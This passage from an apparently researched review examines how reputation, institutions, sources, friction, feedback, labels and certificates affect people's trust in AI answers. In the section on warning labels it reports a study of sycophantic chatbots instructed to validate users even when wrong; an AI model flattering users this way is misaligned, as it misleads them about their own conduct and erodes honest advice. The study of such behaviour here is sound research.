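### Reputation and experience among American users

Surveys can show how people who have never relied on a product view it, though they can't isolate the effect of its name. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) of Profound, a marketing-software company, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Respondents came from an online panel, and Zou weighted their answers by age and education to represent American AI users.

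Respondents ranked the providers they trusted most. Among people who knew of a product but didn't use it, 54% put ChatGPT in their top three, 60% Gemini and 41% Claude. Among Claude's users, 76% put it in their top three. Zou concludes that ChatGPT and Gemini benefit from the fame of OpenAI and Google, while trust in Claude has to come from use.

The gap between users and non-users was 35 points for Claude and 24 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure was 54% among non-users and so 78% among users, slightly above the figure among Claude's users. Claude's gap is therefore wider because its non-users trust it less. ChatGPT's 24-point gap also fits badly with Zou's remark that the famous products' reputations roughly match or exceed their users' experience.

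The non-users of different products are also different people. Nearly everyone in the sample knew of ChatGPT and 86% had used it in the past month, so about 13% knew of it but hadn't used it in that time. These people use some other assistant and may have tried ChatGPT and given it up. For Claude, the equivalent group is about 45% of the sample and probably includes many people who have never tried it. Comparing 54% with 41% therefore means comparing a small group that may have rejected ChatGPT with a large group that may never have considered Claude.

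The percentages should also be compared with chance. Respondents had heard of about six of the eight assistants on average. If each had chosen three of those six at random, every assistant would have been in the top three about half the time, so 54% is only slightly favourable. A high rank doesn't imply much trust either, because respondents had to rank one assistant first whether or not they trusted it. Only 35% to 37% of each major product's users said they trusted AI in general.

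Zou also compared pairs of products among people who had ranked both. Claude beat ChatGPT 59% to 41% and Gemini 66% to 34%, and ChatGPT beat Gemini 60% to 40%. Gemini had led ChatGPT among non-users, but not in this group. The difference could mean that experience overrides reputation, or that people who rank both products differ from people who use only one.

Users chose the products they use, and that is the main obstacle to saying that use caused their trust. The figures for Claude could arise even if nobody ever changed their mind. Of every 100 people in the survey who knew of Claude, about 43 used it and 57 didn't. Applying Zou's percentages gives the following:

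| Of 100 people who know of Claude | Use it | Don't use it | Share who use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank it in their top three | 33 | 23 | 58% |
| Don't | 10 | 34 | 23% |

Suppose that all 56 people in the first row already trusted Claude before they tried any assistant, and that people who trusted it were about two and a half times as likely to take it up. The survey would then show the same 35-point gap, even though using Claude had no effect on anyone's trust. Both effects are probably present, since people learn from using a product and also avoid products they distrust. Zou acknowledges that the survey can't separate the two effects and suggests a trial-based study or one that follows people over time. For example, researchers could give a random half of non-users a free subscription for a month and then compare the two halves' trust.

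The survey also provides little information about whether people believe a chatbot's answers. Zou discusses trust mainly as a belief that the provider will handle sensitive information responsibly. A user who ranks a company first for privacy might still check every fact its model gives them.

### Governments, companies and the products they stand behind

An AI model can also benefit from trust in an institution that did not build it. In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used at least one Chinese AI product and one foreign one. Between February and April 2025, respondents rated the Chinese DeepSeek and the American ChatGPT on two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is a judgement that the system is competent and reliable, and affective trust is an emotional bond, shown, for example, by a willingness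 to share one's feelings with it.

Huang and colleagues use "institutional trust" to mean trust in the government and its AI policies. One of their survey statements, for example, was that the officials responsible for AI governance are trustworthy. The survey did not measure trust in DeepSeek or OpenAI as companies. On average, DeepSeek led by 0.08 points out of 5 on cognitive trust and by 0.26 on affective trust. The lead came mostly from people who trusted the government.

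| Trust score (1 to 5) | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low trust in government** | | | |
| Cognitive | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Affective | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| **High trust in government** | | | |
| Cognitive | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Affective | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

"Low" and "high" here are one standard deviation below and above the average. People with high trust in government also gave ChatGPT higher scores, although the Chinese government has no part in making it and restricts access to it. Some people may trust more things, or agree more readily with statements in a questionnaire. Either tendency could explain why both products' scores rise, but not why DeepSeek's rise more. Huang and colleagues think people who trust the government extend some of that trust to Chinese products, because they see these products as better regulated and closer to their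 own values.

Real differences between the products could also contribute. Most people in mainland China reach ChatGPT through workarounds such as a VPN, which may make it worse to use, and DeepSeek may handle Chinese idiom better. These differences affect everyone, but people who trust the government may care more about them or be less willing to work around the restrictions. An experiment could remove these differences by showing Chinese users the same answers with the two names assigned at random.

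Trust in an institution may have little to do with how accurate people think its model is. DeepSeek's largest advantage was in people's willingness to confide in it. Its lead on competence was at most a fifth of a point, and people with low trust in the government saw no difference.

Trust in government and trust in companies can also be linked to opposite opinions. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a representative American survey from 2023, when chatbots were still new to most people. Those who trusted the government more were more likely to support regulating AI, while those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions. A single question about trust in "institutions" would have hidden this difference, and one that grouped universities with companies could hide a similar one.

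People also seem to judge AI companies partly on qualities that reveal little about their models' accuracy. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, had participants read descriptions of companies that varied in benevolence, adherence to standards, data quality, reliability and transparency. Transparency and benevolence influenced trust the most. Following national or international guidelines also helped, but reliability and data quality mattered less, because participants assumed the technology worked well enough for their limited purposes.

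That assumption may be harmless when someone wants help with a birthday poem, but it is more worrying if people apply it to medical questions, where reliability is the main issue. A company could earn a good name by explaining its technology clearly and asking the public for feedback, without making its model any more accurate. The experiment varied companies' traits rather than real names, so it can't show how much these practices contribute to any actual company's reputation.

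### Evidence that reputation matters little

Some studies have found that reputation plays only a small role in trust. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, a study of 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, found that their ratings of ChatGPT's reputation did not predict their trust in it once the analysis included its other qualities.

That result is weak evidence against an effect of names, because every student rated ChatGPT. The study compared students who thought well of ChatGPT's reputation with students who thought less of it, but no group saw the same answers under an unfamiliar name. ChatGPT's fame could have raised all 115 students' trust by the same amount, and the analysis would not have detected it. The small sample and one-off ratings also make it hard to rule out a modest effect.

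The students had plenty of experience with ChatGPT, which may be another reason reputation counted for little. Those who used it more than once a week rated their trust at 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85 for the others. Frequent users also rated its expertise significantly higher, but not its reputation. This is consistent with experience gradually replacing a name as the basis of trust, although, as in Zou's survey, people who already trusted ChatGPT may just have used it more.

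In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed an even more experienced group, 239 professional programmers who review proposed changes to software. Most had reviewed at least ten changes written by AI. When asked what influenced their initial trust in an AI-written change, 32.3% selected the AI tool's reputation and 57.5% selected the expertise of the person who had prompted it. For changes written by people, 77.9% selected the author's track record.

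Reviewers pay attention to reputation, but they care more about a person's than a tool's. One reason may be that a person can explain a code change and take responsibility for it. A tool's name also appears on both good and bad code. And reviewers can read the code and run tests, so they need a name less than a patient does when judging a chatbot's diagnosis.

The 32.3% is the share of reviewers who said they used the cue, not the size of its effect. Respondents could select any number of cues, and each cue they selected may have mattered a great deal or hardly at all. People may also be unaware of a name's influence or reluctant to admit it. Jansen and colleagues' participants, for instance, were rating the relevance of search results and may not have known that the logo affected their scores.

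Reviewers' stated trust in AI code can also differ from how they treat it. In the survey, 64.9% of respondents reported less initial trust in changes written by AI than in those written by people. Yet Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

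## Designing for calibrated trust

A design for calibrated trust should lower people's reliance on wrong outputs without lowering their reliance on right ones. Many designs lower both by making people more cautious about every output. That may be worthwhile where errors are very harmful, but it does not help people tell right outputs from wrong ones.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

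Developers can start by changing what the AI's answer contains. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. Participants looked for sources and took contradictions as a sign that an answer was unreliable.

The researchers then gave 308 people eight difficult questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a response from an invented AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Some responses contained only the answer, while others added an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

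| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Difference (points) | −11.0 | −4.6 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Right decisions overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. This is because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more likely.

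Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, as a good design should. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers, but it also made people accept more right ones. If these acceptance rates held for a more accurate system, people would make more right decisions with sources and explanations together than with sources alone whenever the system was right more than about 57% of the time. Sources alone would still be better where accepting an error does serious harm.

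Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still answered incorrectly most of the time, but they gave the right answer more often (37.0%) than those who had links and didn't open any (24.2%). Part of that gap may exist because careful people are more likely to open links.

Developers who relied on ratings would have favored explanations over sources. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer, and responses with only an explanation averaged 5.5 out of 7 whether Theta's answer was right or wrong. Responses with only sources scored lower, but their ratings did depend on whether Theta was right, averaging 4.5 for right answers and 3.9 for wrong ones.

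Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not add the contradictions deliberately, so the questions with contradictory explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. No right answer had a contradictory explanation, so it isn't clear whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers.

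Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This is still a proposal, and it would not help with wrong answers whose explanations are consistent. But highlighting could help in other cases, since about seven in ten people accepted answers that the accompanying text contradicted.

### Links and highlighting in AI search

All the sources in that experiment were real and relevant. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested what happens when some sources are not. They showed answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries that appear with search results, to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. The answers covered nine subjects, including gun control, inflation and vaccines. Participants rated how accurate, believable, complete, unbiased and trustworthy each answer was, and whether they would share it with a friend.

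Links raised trust just as much when they were broken, wrong or invented as when they were valid. They also made people click more and spend longer on the results, but this did not lead people to trust the answers with bad links any less. A link can therefore work like a respected name, raising trust among people who never check it.

Popularity figures had a similar effect. Participants trusted an answer more when the page showed that most users had found it helpful than when it showed that few had, even though Li and Aral had drawn the percentages at random.

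Uncertainty highlighting colours parts of an answer by how confident the model is in them. In Li and Aral's study, it lowered trust when the page marked only low-confidence passages, in orange, and lowered it less when the page also marked high-confidence passages, in green. They conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether the model's confidence is high or low, but they did not test green alone. The green passages may have raised trust and partly offset the effect of the orange ones.

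Some participants also saw Google's account of how AI search works, including its assurance that the system uses "high quality web results" to reduce errors. Seeing this account had no effect on average trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. Because the text was the same for every answer, it could not have helped anyone tell a good answer from a bad one.

The experiment measured trust and willingness to share, not whether people could recognise errors. A fall in trust after highlighting could therefore be good or bad, depending on which answers people came to doubt. The result for links is easier to judge, because a broken or invented link is a reason for doubt and people's trust did not reflect it.

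### Checking explanations automatically

If users rarely check, software could do some of the checking for them. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) presents such a check for people who can't see the picture an AI is describing, such as blind users. In one example, a model is asked the time of day in a photograph and answers "noon", when the right answer is "afternoon". Its explanation mentions a clock on a building and shadows that suggest the sun is overhead.

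The check produces two scores, visual fidelity and contrastiveness. For visual fidelity, a language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture, and a second model answers them by looking at the picture. The score is the share of "yes" answers. Here it was 0.50, partly because the shadows did not match the explanation. Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer over the alternatives. It was 0.57, because the explanation never gave the time on the clock and so fitted "afternoon" nearly as well as "noon". Multiplying the two gives a combined score of about 0.29.

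Participants judged the model's answers without seeing the pictures. Showing them the combined score beside the explanation raised the accuracy of their judgements by 11.1 percentage points and lowered the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. They also seem to have accepted more right answers, because rejecting more wrong ones could explain the whole gain in accuracy only if more than about 70% of the answers they saw were wrong.

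The scores are only as reliable as the check that produces them. On one set of everyday pictures, the combined score was about 0.3 higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones. But for GPT-4o's explanations of photographs taken by blind people, it was slightly lower for right answers, though this difference could be due to chance. A user who had learned to trust the score on everyday pictures would have no way to notice that it no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

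### Making people think first

Other designs leave the answer as it is and change what the user has to do. Because people can skip an explanation and go straight to the answer, cognitive forcing makes them think before they can accept a recommendation, for example by delaying it, hiding it until they ask for it, or having them answer first. Buçinca and colleagues studied this approach in 2021, before chatbots were common, as a way to reduce over-reliance.

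*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three kinds of friction with language model advice. About 400 people answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The researchers divided participants into four groups, one of which saw the advice unchanged. The others saw one of the following:

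- A disclaimer at the end of every piece of advice, reminding the user to verify it.
- Red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability.
- An implicit answer, which argued for an option without naming it or left the last step of a calculation to the user.

The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their own first answer.

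| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Switched to wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

Highlighting and implicit answers made people follow wrong advice much less often. They also seem to have made people follow right advice less often, although those decreases were not statistically significant. Neither design significantly improved the ratio between the two rates, but the disclaimer did. It was also the only design with which people followed right advice more often.

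That success is hard to rely on. It comes from only two logic questions, and none of the designs improved the ratio for the jars. The researchers compared ratios twelve times, so one result just past the usual significance threshold could easily be due to chance. It's also unclear how the disclaimer would have worked. The wording was the same on right and wrong advice, so it could only have helped by making people read more carefully, yet people who saw it spent about as long on the advice as people who didn't. The researchers also warn that users may learn to ignore a message that appears every time.

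Friction also has drawbacks. With implicit answers, people took nearly twice as long over the advice about the jars, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. Participants rated all three designs as less helpful than plain advice, so a company that chose by ratings would use none of them. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they were wrong about whether to follow the advice than when they were right.

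### Telling people when the AI was wrong

Friction gives people time to think, but that may not help if they lack the knowledge to spot an error. Another approach is to tell them afterwards whether the AI was right. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed four questions with an AI assistant that was either right on all four or wrong on all four, and then discussed a fifth. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

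In the third experiment, the fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who had received feedback, 67% abandoned their correct answer when the assistant had a perfect record, compared with 21% when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference.

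Feedback therefore protected people from a bad assistant but not from the mistakes of a good one. It helped them judge how far to trust the assistant in general, as a maker's name might also do. In the first experiment, everyone received feedback, and the assistant was right about the last question half the time. People accepted 76% of its right answers and 82% of its wrong ones. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that feedback helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. These were the questions participants had been least sure about. When a later experiment used questions that participants had firmer views on, the assistant persuaded them of 78% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, a difference just short of statistical significance.

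Participants also trusted the assistants from the start. Without feedback, assistants persuaded participants about 90% of the time on the last question, whatever their record. With feedback, participants relied less on the bad assistants as they learned of the errors. This suggests that feedback works mainly by reducing the trust people start with.

A quiz tournament is a more natural example. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams, each of which chose two of 16 AI systems as teammates. The systems had nicknames such as "Magicarp", so players could not judge them by their makers. An AI could answer a question on its own, and a wrong answer counted against the team, but the team could mute an AI for the rest of a game. One team muted an AI immediately after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was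 Christ.

An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team muted it. Teams muted up to 30% more on subjects that were difficult for the AIs, such as music and spatial reasoning, so their trust depended on the task. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have by leaving their AIs on, and these eight got 79% of the benefit that perfect knowledge of the questions and the AIs' behaviour would have given them. However, in 73% of cases teams muted an AI later than they should have, after it had already lost them points.

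Quiz players hear the right answer within seconds and know enough to recognise a foolish one. Someone who asks a chatbot about a diet or a legal dispute may not learn for months, or ever, whether the advice was good. A developer could partly make up for this by offering new users practice questions from their own field with known answers. For birdwatchers, these could be photographs with confirmed identifications, which would be easy to find. This is only a suggestion, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues indicate that practice questions that are too easy may make users less ready to doubt the system when it is wrong, by showing them a perfect record.

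### Trustworthiness labels

Labels are meant to save users this work by giving them someone else's judgement. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants, each with an invented brand's logo. Most products had a traffic-light label, with green for high trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and red for low. Participants read that the colours reflected the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI.

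Trust and intention to use were highest for products with a green label and lowest for those with a red one, and people were willing to pay more for products with a better label. Products with no label got about the same ratings as those with a yellow one. If real buyers react the same way, leaving the label off helps makers of red-label products and hurts makers of green-label ones.

The labels did not affect people's opinion of the brands. Perhaps people judge a product without blaming or crediting its maker. But participants had seen 16 unfamiliar logos, each with its product only once, and rated the brands later, so they may have forgotten which logo went with which colour. The invented brands also had no reputation to lose, so the result may not apply to a well-known company.

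Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random, so the products with green labels were no better than the others. This is a sound way to measure a label's effect, but it also shows how easily a label can create unwarranted trust. Pfeuffer acknowledges that adequate objective criteria for assigning the levels do not yet exist. Combining seven criteria into one colour is also a problem, because a product that protects privacy well but often makes mistakes could get the same yellow light as one that rarely makes mistakes but protects privacy poorly.

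*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments that a label certifying an AI system as trustworthy raised people's trust in it and their intention to use it. The effect was larger when the label listed the principles of trustworthy AI.

People who had seen a certified system also trusted uncertified ones less. This is reasonable if most good systems are certified, but if certification is voluntary and expensive, the lower trust could penalise a small developer whose model is just as good as a certified one. As Pfeuffer points out, a missing certificate can mean that a product failed or that nobody assessed it.

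### A warning about flattery

Warning labels instead aim to reduce trust in a system with a known fault. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested them on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. The 2,610 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

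One group saw no label. The other groups saw one of three banners above the conversation. The first said that the chatbot was an AI, the second added that "it may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also warned that this can harm people's relationships and well-being. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they thought they had been in the right and whether they intended to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

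Simply telling people that the chatbot was an AI, which some lawmakers have proposed requiring, had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two warnings about flattery lowered trust in the chatbot's morality by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. The warnings did not significantly change people's belief that they had been in the right or their intention to make amends.

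Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence. They suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the warnings left intact. People may also accept that others fall for flattery but doubt that they would themselves.

The evidence for this gap is weaker than the paper's title implies. With the warnings, people's belief that they had been in the right fell by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than their trust in the chatbot's performance did. The margins of error allow for a fall of up to 0.2. The researchers had planned to treat an effect as absent only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15, which they couldn't do for this belief. So the warnings, which slightly reduced trust in the chatbot, may also have slightly reduced its influence. The experiment also didn't test the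 same warnings on an honest chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have lost trust in that one too.

### Stated trust as a target

Even so, the studies of labels give good reason not to make stated trust the goal. Pfeuffer's traffic-light labels changed stated trust a great deal, although the products were the same. The warnings about flattery lowered it, as they should have, but produced no clear change in what people believed or planned to do. In an experiment without feedback, Jones and colleagues found that participants rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet the two persuaded people about equally often (89% and 90% of the time).

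A company could raise the trust people report by adding a badge, and a regulator could lower it by requiring a warning, without either change helping anyone make better decisions. Trust surveys are still useful for predicting whether people will try a product.

### Adding a track record to the name

Pfeuffer cites research in which people trusted AI from universities and research institutions more than AI from private companies. An institution's name can be reasonable evidence about a system as a whole, but it is the same on every answer, so it can't help users tell which answers to trust. The proposals below would give users more specific evidence, though the experiments above support them only indirectly.

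One way to calibrate trust is to show the system's error rate for the user's own task beside the maker's name. The app in the earlier vireo example was right 90% of the time overall, but 99% of the time when it named the common species and only 32% when it named the rare one. A user who knows only the overall figure, or only that the app is from Cornell, may accept all 200 answers, including the 20 wrong ones.

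Suppose instead that the app displays the error rate for whichever species it names. A user who accepts only answers naming the common species will accept 95% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Their sensitivity rises from zero to about 3.3, although they know no more about birds than before. They could do even better by asking an experienced birder about the 28 doubtful answers, since 9 of them are right. An error rate can raise sensitivity only if it differs between answers, so a single figure for the whole app would leave sensitivity at zero, as the name does.

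The quiz tournament suggests that people will use this kind of information, because teams muted their AIs more on the subjects where the AIs did badly. But those players had watched the mistakes happen, and a printed percentage may make less of an impression. Error rates would also be hard to calculate for a general chatbot, because the software would have to identify the kind of task in each question. The rates would need updating whenever the company changed the model. They would also have to come from conditions like the user's, because an app tested on clear recordings may do much worse on a phone recording made on a windy day.

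A second proposal is to state what a system has and hasn't been tested on. A bird app might say that its makers had tested it on spring songs in the eastern United States but not on winter calls or on mockingbirds. In Pfeuffer's study, people gave products with no information a middling level of trust, which suggests that leaving such gaps blank also affects trust. A "not tested" label may make people more cautious than no label would, although nobody in that study saw one.

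The record should also include the number of tests, because apps with perfect records can have different error rates. If an app makes no mistakes in 20 tests, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. After 300 tests without a mistake, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

### Is a certificate just another name?

Companies have an interest in choosing tests that make them look good, so a third proposal is to have an independent body run the tests and certify the results. As de Almeida and colleagues note, audit findings are usually written for experts and regulators, and a certificate puts them in a form that ordinary users can understand.

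The objection to certificates is that users who can't assess a model can't assess its certifier either, so they exchange trust in one name for trust in another. Suppose that half of all bird models are good, and that a strict certifier passes 95% of the good ones and 5% of the weak ones. A certified model then has a 95% chance of being good. If a lenient certifier passes 95% of the good models and 80% of the weak ones, the chance is only 54%, barely better than the 50% chance without a certificate. The two certificates may look equally official, and a certifier that depends on fees from the companies it assesses has a reason to be lenient.

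But a certificate can be tied to tests that other people can repeat. In the earlier example, good models were right 95% of the time and weak ones 70%. Suppose a certifier gives each model 100 new photographs and requires at least 85 correct identifications. Almost every good model would pass, and fewer than one weak model in a thousand would. If the certifier publishes its method and results, a rival laboratory or a birding club could run the same test on other photographs, and a lenient certifier would soon be found out. Most users would never read the results, but they would benefit because someone could. A company's general reputation can't be tested this way, because it doesn't commit the company to any particular claim about the model.

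For this to work, the certificate has to state the model version, the task and the pass mark, and the developer must not have used the photographs in training. The certificate should also expire when the model changes. A badge that only reads "trustworthy AI" meets none of these conditions, even though similar badges raised trust in the experiments.

Even a certificate tied to good tests would mainly help people choose between systems. The app in the vireo example would probably pass the test with 100 photographs, because most of them would show common birds. It would then display its certificate beside its identifications of the rare species too, even though about two-thirds of those identifications are wrong. To prevent this, the certifier would have to test the app on rare species separately and publish a result for each.
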